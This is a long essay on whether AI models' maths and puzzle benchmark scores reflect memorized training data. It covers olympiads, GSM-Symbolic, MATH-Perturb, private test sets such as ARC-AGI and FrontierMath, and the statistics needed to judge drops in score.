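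The Putnam competition for American undergraduates offers the best conditions of these tests. MathArena arranged with the organizers to submit six sets of solutions to the December 2025 contest, and the official jury marked them, knowing that they came from language models. All the systems predated the contest. The top scorer among them was DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, run inside a program that organizes its attempts at a proof. Its score of 86% would have placed it among the top three human participants.

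### The International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each country's best school students face six problems over two days, each worth 7 points. People often summarize an AI's result there by its medal. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the rule that at most about half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. Gold therefore goes to roughly the top twelfth of an already selected group, and the score needed for it depends on the year.

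MathArena tested six publicly available models on the July 2025 problems. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and picked the best by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. MathArena's own graders then marked the chosen proofs as they had for the USAMO. A grader who looked at some of the rejected proofs thought scores would have been below 10% without this selection. The table shows the two best models.

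| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 |

Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5 reached the 19 points needed for a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro was released before the exam, so training on the solutions can't explain its 13.3 points. GPT-5 was released in August, when solutions had been online for weeks, and we can't rule out that the last stages of its training included some of them.

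If GPT-5 saw the published solutions in training, they helped it little. It scored 38%, with zero on two problems, and did worse than the older Gemini on Problem 3. Someone who had studied the solutions would have done far better. This is evidence against the idea that a model released after a contest must owe its score to training on that contest. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 never saw the solutions, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that small models could train on up to ten copies of a test without scoring any better.

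OpenAI and Google DeepMind meanwhile announced much better results for experimental systems that the public couldn't use. Both systems scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). They solved five problems completely and failed on the sixth.

Google and OpenAI had their solutions graded differently. The Sizzle reports that Google took part in the IMO's official arrangement for AI companies. OpenAI reportedly declined to, and had three former medallists mark its solutions. *IMO 2025 (2025)*, a blog post about that year's olympiad, objects to the word "official" altogether. It argues that having a couple of the olympiad's graders look at some proofs is very different from grading "through channels endorsed by all official personnel", and that somebody outside the companies should set the conditions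 and publish them.

*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raises the related worry that companies can keep quiet about bad results, whereas a contestant's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero. The announced scores are therefore a biased sample of what AI systems achieved, though this doesn't make any particular score wrong.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals told us little, even if we accept them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available, had already solved a problem of medium difficulty and come close on two easier ones. The experimental systems did not solve the hardest problem, so they had little room to show anything new. This is a fair point about progress, but it matters less to the dispute about training data. A complete proof of a new problem is evidence against the exact-item version of the objection even if the problem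 was only moderately hard.

### The perfect scores of 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (which runs the social network RedNote), said that their systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO in Shanghai. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), which relays a report from the news agency AFP.

In that report, Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Nobody was allowed to help the system, and the organizers did the marking. If that account is accurate, the exact problems can't have been in the training data. But a ban on human help doesn't by itself exclude web search, and people post solutions to olympiad problems soon after the exam.

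So far, the claim of official grading is supported mainly by the companies' own statements. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), citing unnamed analysts, says that the organizers graded only these two systems, but it quotes no organizer. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* attributes the phrase "the IMO's official judging process" to Xiaohongshu. The headlines from that July on the International Mathematical Olympiad's news page (2026) cover the ceremonies and two former contestants who had won Fields Medals, but none mentions an AI score.

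Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported four more perfect scores on the same problems, from systems made by OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul reports that AI agents based on Claude did the marking. On the USAMO, a Claude judge gave Claude's proofs 12 points more than people did, so these scores need a human check before anyone relies on them.

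Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports a test of eight models on the six problems, with the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one more than gold required, at a cost of 12 cents. Its weights are open, so anyone can download them. If Cline used the weights DeepSeek released with the V4 series in April 2026, nobody can have added the July problems to them afterwards, and outsiders can repeat the test on the same file. A closed model offers no such assurance. However, Cline was advertising its own programming tool, and chance can greatly affect the score from a single run on six problems.

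The gold cutoff fell from 35 points in 2025 to 29 in 2026, which suggests that the later problems were harder for people. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), the second-place team earned full marks on Problems 1 and 4 but lost 14 of 42 possible points on Problem 2 and 15 of 42 on Problem 3. A perfect AI score would mean that a system solved problems that some of the world's best young mathematicians did not fully solve.

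Organizers of other olympiads have noticed the trouble over grading. In the minutes of an International Olympiad in Informatics committee (IOI, 2025), one member warns of the "immense backlash" that the IMO faced over AI companies, with lack of transparency among the main complaints. For August 2026, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence invited AI systems to register in advance for a separate competition with its own ranking (IOAI, *AI Model Track*). Advance registration makes it possible to count the entrants that do badly, which can't be done from company announcements.

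### A limited stock of techniques

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that olympiad problems are new only on the surface. Setters and contestants share a fairly small stock of techniques, such as looking at remainders, colouring a board or finding a quantity that never changes. Books and forums explain all of them with thousands of worked examples. A model trained on this material may only need to pick the technique that fits.

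Some of the evidence supports this. Balunovic and colleagues sorted the answer problems by subject and averaged accuracy over all the models they tested. It was 69% in number theory and 65% in algebra, where standard techniques often suffice, but 56% in geometry and 49% in combinatorics. Most of the correct geometry solutions put the figure into coordinates and calculated, avoiding the geometrical idea. Human contestants may also find geometry and combinatorics harder, so the comparison would be more informative with their scores for each subject.

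Balunovic and colleagues claim that the problems in new competitions require new high-level strategies. That seems too strong for the AIME, given the similar problems they found online. The claim is more plausible for the last problem of an IMO.

Problem 6 of IMO 2025 is the sceptic's best example. The task is to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid of squares with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and every column. The best arrangement uses 2,112 tiles, while the obvious one, which leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills the rest with strips, uses 4,048.

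On a 4 × 4 grid, the obvious plan of leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles. Five are enough if you instead leave uncovered the second square in the top row, the fourth in the second row, the first in the third row and the third in the bottom row. One 2 × 2 tile then fills the centre, and four dominoes go around it like the sails of a windmill. A solver has to abandon the natural pattern, find the windmill pattern, and then prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles.

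All six models MathArena tested scored zero on this problem, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems failed too. We would expect this if models can apply known techniques but can't come up with an unfamiliar idea, but also if they simply do worse on harder problems. All but five of the human contestants lost points somewhere that year, and nobody concludes that they can only repeat what was in their textbooks. To separate the two explanations, we would need problems that are easy for people but require an unusual idea, or hard problems that can be solved by long but routine work.

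Later results make the failure look less like a fixed limit. If the perfect scores of 2026 hold up, models can now solve even the hardest IMO problems, though a sceptic may answer that those problems happened to suit known methods. The USAMO results are harder to explain this way. The techniques it requires were as public in March 2025, when most models scored below 5%, as they were a year later, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74%. Models from both years had presumably been trained on the same techniques, so having them in the training data was not enough to score well. Either developers added many worked proofs between the two contests, or the models became better at choosing and combining techniques.

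## Do procedurally generated tasks rule out memorization?

Olympiads supply a few dozen new problems a year, while a computer program can generate thousands in a second by putting random values into a template or a set of rules. Researchers call these problems *procedurally generated tasks*. If the program draws the values after a model's training has ended, the exact problem is very unlikely to have been in the training data. Testers then don't need to search the data or trust a stated training cutoff.

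### From one problem to 46 million

The problem about Maria's apples makes a simple template:

*[Name] has [n] [objects]. She gives [1/k] of them to her [relative] and then buys [m] more. How many [objects] does she have?*

The answer is always n − n/k + m. The program must also ensure that k divides n, so that the number of apples given away is a whole number.

Let k be 2, 3, 4 or 5, let n have two digits, and let m be any whole number from 10 to 49. There are 45 suitable values of n for k = 2, 30 for k = 3, 22 for k = 4 and 18 for k = 5. Combining these 115 pairs of k and n with the 40 values of m gives 4,600 sets of numbers. If the program also chooses among 100 names, 20 kinds of object and 5 relatives, it can produce 46 million different problems.

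Suppose the training data happens to contain 1,000 random problems from this very template. The chance that a newly generated problem is one of them is about 1 in 46,000. But the names make no difference to the answer, and there are only 4,600 sets of numbers. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 has the same numbers as the new problem is

1 − (1 − 1/4,600)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 20%

So this generator practically rules out that the training data contained the exact item, but the data may still have contained the same problem in other words, with Ben's marbles in place of Maria's apples. Testers can fix this by letting n and m run into the thousands. But that makes the arithmetic harder, and a model may then fail for reasons unrelated to memory.

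A model may have memorized the template itself, however wide the range of numbers. The same steps solve all 46 million problems, so a model that learned them from the problem about Tom's stamps can solve every one. Similarly, Qwen2.5 could solve freshly generated arithmetic problems, but it had presumably learned the rules of arithmetic from its training data. A generator also helps only as long as testers keep producing new problems. A program generated the ZebraLogic puzzles too, but once a fixed set was published, copies could end up in training data.

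### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple ran the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from the school arithmetic test GSM8K into templates, then generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, which gave them 50 tests of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in every prompt.

They also made some templates harder. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and another gives a 25% discount on bills over $10. In another set of questions, the added clause doesn't affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini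 and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
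| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that GSM8K questions might have leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that language models can't reason logically, but "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data". This hypothesis is close to the template version of the objection, applied to how these models work in general.

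The results for new names and numbers don't support such a general conclusion. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the performance of all models drops, but in their results GPT-4o's score hardly changed and o1-mini's rose.

The irrelevant clauses are better evidence for it, because they lowered the scores of all of these models sharply. School problems rarely contain a number that isn't needed, so a model that has learned their usual form will try to use every number. But pupils may do the same, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Some of the questions are also unclear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reasonable reader could think the donation should affect the answer.

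### How much can 100 questions show?

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For a model that answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 90% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from 84% to 96%. Many of the drops in the study are smaller than this margin.

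Mirzadeh and colleagues were surprised that Gemma2-9b's best and worst results on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart, although only names and numbers differed between tests. Chance also explains this gap. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each question, its best and worst results would typically be about 18 points apart.

To check for significance, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new results with the original score as if the original score were exactly known. If 50 results have a standard deviation of 3 points, their average has a standard error of 3/√50, or about 0.4 points, so a one-point drop counts as significant. But the original score comes from one answer to each of 100 questions and could be off by several points.

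Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment on 20 of the 21 open models and analysed it differently. For each model they fitted the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·v + u

where p is the probability of a correct answer and v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term u differs from template to template, since some are harder for the model than others, and b measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. Statisticians call this a mixed model. It compares each question with its own variants, so differences in difficulty between questions don't blur the result. To estimate the uncertainty, they redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, always keeping the 50 versions of a template together, because the answers to them aren't independent.

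Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect about one false alarm. After a standard correction for this, only the change for Microsoft's Phi-2 remained significant, with a drop from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other 19 models may still have dropped. In the new data, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop over all 20 was about 5 points, which 100 questions are too few to detect reliably. Llama 3 8B Instruct missed the threshold with a drop of 7.1 points, although Mathstral met it with a drop of 6.9. But 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same questions, and nearly every model would do worse if the new versions were slightly harder than the originals.

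Some individual figures also changed a lot. Google's Gemma-7b lost 24 points in the original study and 0.3 in the repetition. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the available version of a model may have changed in the meantime. For Gemma-7b, a copying error may be a simpler explanation, because the original study lists the same score on the variants, 25.6%, for this model and its instruction-tuned version.

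### Larger numbers and unfamiliar formats

The new versions do seem to be harder, because they contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the sets in the share of numbers below any given value. The statistic was 0.12, so for some value, the share of numbers below it was 12 percentage points lower in the new versions.

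They then added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so that every extra digit adds one to the total. Maria's 24 and 10 give 1.38 + 1 = 2.38, while 240 and 100 would give 4.38. Once they included this total in the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

The results don't show that larger numbers fully explain those four cases. In Gemma-2b, the odds of a correct answer on a new version were 0.42 times the odds on the original, and adjusting for larger numbers raised this ratio only to 0.49. In Phi-3.5-mini, the same adjustment raised the ratio from 0.33 to 0.59. Larger numbers seem to account for part of the drop in these models, and the rest is too small to distinguish from chance with 100 questions.

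Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this possibility. They had widened the ranges a little, because not every value satisfies a template's conditions, but found that the models rarely made arithmetic mistakes. Of the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference lowers the chance of making no mistake from about 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

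Długosz and colleagues also rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four new formats, two in ordinary language and two in Python. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of these formats. Phi-2 still scored lower on the new versions than on the originals when it answered in ordinary language, but not when it wrote a short program and a computer did the calculation. With programs, its score on the new versions rose from 39.7% to over 60%, while its score on the originals rose only slightly. If memorized answers had inflated the original score, we would expect writing programs to lower it. It seems more likely that Phi-2 had the right method for the new versions but made arithmetic mistakes.

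Llama 3 8B failed differently, often returning nothing with both new formats in ordinary language, and its score on the original questions fell from 55% to about 20%. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. All 20 models are small by current standards, and none is recent, so these findings don't carry over directly to the leading models.

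### The reply from Apple

An earlier critique by Desi Ivanova and colleagues also argued that many of the drops were not significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in the current version of their paper that this is true under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions for treating each answer like the toss of a biased coin.

They give the example of a pupil who can do all primary-school questions and no secondary-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil scores 50% every time, without the variation that coin tosses would produce. They argue that a true reasoner who has solved a question should likewise always solve it again when only the names change. Gemma2-9b did not always do so. Mirzadeh and colleagues leave it to readers to decide which assumptions are better.

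They are right that individual questions matter as well as totals, and the later mixed model accounts for both. But inconsistency is not evidence of memorization. A language model that makes a random slip in one problem out of ten will sometimes solve a question and fail its renamed version, and will do the reverse just as often, even if it has memorized nothing. Memorization would make it do better on the originals than on the variants, which is what the significance tests were meant to check.

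### Changing the method as well as the numbers

Changing only the numbers in a problem template leaves the solution method the same. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and had mathematically trained PhD students write two new versions of each by hand, changing as few words as possible. The old method still works on the *simple* version but not on the *hard* one.

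In one of the problems, three of ten people at a round table are picked at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a fixed order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices succeed and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the same as finding the probability of three consecutive seats and answered 1/12.

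| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple changes made little difference to most models. In an earlier study of MATH templates, older models lost 58% to 80% of their score. Huang and colleagues take this contrast as a sign of progress.

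MetaMath is the exception, and its results show what memorization looks like. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's practice set, which developers may freely train on, and 115 from its test set. MetaMath solved 32% of the practice problems but only 5% of the test problems. After the simple change, it solved 7% and 8%, so its advantage on the practice problems disappeared. o1-mini solved 94% of the practice problems and 95% of the test problems in their original form, and 93% and 97% after the simple change, so its score can't have depended on remembering particular problems.

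All 18 models did much worse after the hard changes, partly because the new problems are harder, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also points this out. Many of the changes raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number too large to check every case, which would make the problems harder for people too.

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read wrong answers to the hard versions and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from applying the original problem's method or conditions where they no longer held. The estimates rest on 20 errors, so the true share for o1-mini could be from about a fifth to three fifths. Models rarely just repeated the original answer. For most of them, less than a tenth of the errors matched it.

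In another experiment, the models saw the original problem and its solution before they tried the hard version. This helped with some problems but led to new mistakes on others, and for most models the net gain was under 5 points. The problems were equally hard with and without the example, so the new mistakes are better evidence that a familiar solution can mislead a model. But some answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway.

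### Changing the rules

Testers can also keep the kind of task but change a rule that people normally take for granted. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They asked models to add in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 45 + 36 is 82, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights' and bishops' starting squares swapped.

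A model might fail such a task only because it hadn't understood the new rule. To check for this, the researchers added easy control questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of the time. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the new rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones.

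Wu, Qiu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that only work under familiar conditions. That seems a fair reading of the results, although most adults would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. The researchers did not claim that the altered tasks were absent from the training data. Base 9 is not a new idea, and some programming languages count from 1. The tasks test whether a model can use a method under less common conditions, not whether it could succeed without having seen the method.

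There is less evidence on newer models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that two small models trained by reinforcement learning did much worse when a problem's rules contradicted familiar facts. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model from 64.2% to 36.0%. Models this small are a poor guide to frontier models. The reasoning models that Nezhurina and colleagues tested were steadier than ordinary ones but still erratic.

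The results of *MATH-Perturb* also suggest that stronger models lose less of their score when problems are changed. After the hard changes, Llama 3.1 8B kept 27% of its original score, GPT-4o 59% and o1-mini 83%. If this pattern has continued, the leading models of 2026 should lose little on the same problems, but this extrapolates from models that are now well out of date.

### Drops and steady scores

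A model may score lower on generated problems because the numbers are larger, the problems are harder or the prompt format is unfamiliar, and a sceptic has to rule out these explanations before blaming memorization. The comparison that exposed MetaMath comes close to ruling them out, because added difficulty should affect scores on practice and test problems about equally.

When a model's score stays level on newly generated variants, as GPT-4o's and o1-mini's did on GSM-Symbolic, the model can't have depended on having seen the exact questions, or paraphrases of them if the numbers vary enough. But the template and the method may still have been in its training data.

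Developers can even use a generator to produce training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this with Phi-3.5, training it on 10,000 problems with one added clause, generated from 50 templates, and testing it on problems from other templates. The model improved slightly on problems with one added clause and got worse on problems with two. This is a small case of shallow generalization, and a tester who had tried only the problems with one added clause would have missed the decline.

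## Do private test sets rule it out?

Examiners can also write one set of problems and keep it secret, which saves them from writing new ones for every test. Nobody can scrape an unpublished *private test set* from the web, so a developer can't train on it by accident. But the problems can leak, and a model can learn a lot about a test without training on its questions.

### Who sees the questions

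If a developer has released a model's weights, examiners can run the model on their own computers and keep the test questions private. But most of the leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testing them means sending the developer every question, though not the answers.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, keeps two secret sets for this reason. Contestants in its annual competition submit a program and never see the tasks in the *fully private* set. The foundation uses the *semi-private* set to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and it requires the developers to agree not to retain the data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) still reports some risk of a leak, and outsiders can't check whether a developer keeps its promise.

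Withholding the answers protects a test only if the questions are hard to answer. People took an average of 2.7 minutes to solve a task from ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series. At that rate, one person could answer all 120 semi-private tasks in under six hours, so the protection depends almost entirely on the agreement. A developer would gain much less from having only the questions to a test of research-level mathematics.

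Published scores can also reveal information about secret questions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks from the original ARC-AGI and disclosed about 10,000 scores. If a team adds a routine for mirror images and its score rises by two points, the team learns that two of the hidden tasks probably involve mirror images.

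A team can benefit from repeated submissions even if it learns nothing about the tasks. Suppose it submits 100 versions of a program, each of which would solve 20% of such tasks on average. On a test of 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 points. If the versions' results vary independently, the best one will typically score about 2.5 standard errors above the average, or roughly 30%. Real versions of a program resemble one another, so the gain would be smaller. In 2025, ARC Prize showed contestants only their scores on the semi-private set during the competition and used the fully private set once, at the end.

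Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that secrecy also makes a result harder to verify. They propose publishing the numbers a reference model computes when it reads a question, instead of the question itself. Other models could answer from a translation of these numbers, but developers couldn't use them for ordinary training. This may not keep the questions secret, because anyone who can get a model to answer a question in this form could presumably ask it to repeat the question.

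### What secrecy prevents

Angulo and colleagues claim that a private test set closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model. Four of the five run through the training data.

| What the training data contained | Example | Does secrecy prevent it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test item | A website copies a question and its answer | Yes, unless the item leaks | Keeping the test private |
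| The item's source | A secret law exam takes its cases from published judgments | No, the judgments were already public | Questions that no single source answers |
| The later outcome | A question from 2023 asks which of five drugs will pass its trial, and the model has read the 2025 results | No, the results come out anyway | Questions still unresolved at the training cutoff |
| The pattern | A secret arithmetic test uses the template of Maria's apples | No, similar problems are everywhere | Changing details that shouldn't matter and comparing scores |

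A model may also obtain answers during the test itself, which keeping them out of the training data does nothing to prevent.

The examples support the claim, but training data can't help in all of these ways on every test. A puzzle made of invented coloured shapes has no source document, and no later event will reveal its answer. If such a puzzle stays secret, a model can learn only its pattern from the training data. Keeping a test secret therefore rules out more for abstract puzzles than for medicine or law, where questions usually come from published cases.

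Angulo and colleagues count an item as leaked if keeping the test secret would have prevented the exposure, so the first row includes translations and paraphrases of the item but not near-duplicates that somebody wrote independently. The Quora question that closely matched an AIME problem is probably one of these near-duplicates. As far as anyone knows, it was neither a copy of the problem nor its source, so it fits none of the rows well. Private sets can rule out that the training data contained the exact item or a paraphrase made from it, but not that someone had already posed the same problem.

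Few publications report which of these routes they have closed. Of the 38 documents in Angulo and colleagues' sample, two fully described their controls against leaked items, and none dealt with all five routes.

### ARC-AGI-2

In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the model gets a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. In one task, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes around it and fit them into holes of the same shape. The tasks require no specialist knowledge, and at least two ordinary people solved each one.

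The designers took care to make the public and secret sets comparable, and people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public evaluation, semi-private and fully private sets. A large gap between a model's scores on the public and secret tasks would therefore suggest contamination. The designers also compared candidate tasks with one another and removed overlaps where one program would probably have solved both. If they did this well, a model can't solve a secret task just by reusing the rule of a public one from the same pool.

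In May 2025, the best models scored 3.0% on the semi-private set, which Chollet and colleagues considered too low to mean anything. By the end of the year, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026, the best score was above 90%.

Unless the tasks leaked, memorized answers can't explain this rise. But in the foundation's report on its 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues argue that training data helped in another way. ARC Prize gives models the grids as lists of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as ARC's colour code does. This is unlikely to be a guess, and in the standard colour code for computer terminals, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data.

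They call this a new form of overfitting. A model that can reason a little beyond what it has seen may do well on secret tasks if these resemble the public ones closely enough. They can't tell whether developers did this deliberately, or how much it raised the scores. Knowing the colour code doesn't show that the model had seen any secret task, because it could have learned the code from the hundreds of tasks ARC published for people to train on.

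OpenAI's o3 scored only 3% in May 2025, although ARC's public training tasks had been online since 2019, so familiarity with the format was not enough for a high score. Developers may since have trained on far more puzzles of this kind. The winning program in the 2025 competition relied heavily on artificially generated examples, although it reached only 24% on the fully private set. Presenting the secret tasks in an unfamiliar notation, such as letters in place of digits, would be one way to measure the effect of this training. Scores should fall if models depend on practice with ARC's format.

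### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize switched to simple turn-based games. Models get no instructions and have to find out by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. The score depends partly on how many moves a model needs compared with people. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so practice on the public games should help less.

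Scores on the public games are therefore weak evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on all 25, including with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI released after the games were public. The researchers didn't tell the models the name of the benchmark or which game they were playing, but a model might still recognize a game by how it looks or behaves. They claim only that the public set is no longer challenging.

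OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, played the semi-private games in two setups. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The table gives some of the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

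| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model had the same weights in both setups, so anything it had memorized in training was available in both. The 37-point difference between its best scores must come from what it could keep track of while playing. This suggests that much of its success depended on information it gathered during the game, since a player who had memorized the right sequence of moves would have less need to remember what happened earlier.

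The difference doesn't rule out memorization, however. Even a memorized solution is easier to carry out if you remember how far you have got. Both setups also used the same games, so a leak could have raised both scores. But recall alone doesn't explain why Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7% in one setup and only 35.2% in the standard one. A sceptic might still see the 96.7% as a sign of recall, since the model achieved it without reasoning first.

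Astra's efficiency is similarly ambiguous. With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. We would expect this from a player who already knew the games, but also from one who plans well once it understands the rules. Recordings of the games could help decide between these explanations by showing whether Astra tried things out on the first level, as a newcomer has to, or headed straight for the goal as if from memory.

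ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. This looks more like working out the game than recalling a solution, although ARC Prize chose the example and the main scores did not come from this setup.

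TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a misleading comparison that had spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. People compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from a more generous setup, with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, and the more generous setup can't account for it because both scores come from the standard one.

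### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. The problems in Tier 4, the hardest, require research-level work. Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a program can check, whereas nobody knows the answers to the open problems that Epoch has collected separately.

Epoch keeps most of FrontierMath secret from the public, but not from OpenAI, which paid for its development. In January 2025, after criticism that it had not been open about this, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch also holds back the solutions to some problems so it can check OpenAI's results independently.

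A developer could keep such a promise and still benefit from access to the problems. It could try several versions of a model on them and release the one that scores highest, which selects for the test without training on it. Even if the versions are equally good, the highest score will tend to overstate the model's ability, as in the example of the 100 programs. The held-back problems are therefore a fairer test, as long as OpenAI doesn't learn the scores on them during development.

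When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI reports 98%.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score in 2025 would have been 58%. The early models, which scored 5%, would then have solved about 9% of the sound problems. The corrections therefore explain only a small part of the rise.

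A score of 97.6% on 43 problems means one failure. If Epoch held back the solutions to 15 of them, for example, Astra must have solved at least 14 of those 15, which OpenAI's access to the other solutions can't explain. When the overall score is this high, the scores on accessible and held-back problems can differ very little, whatever the exact number of each.

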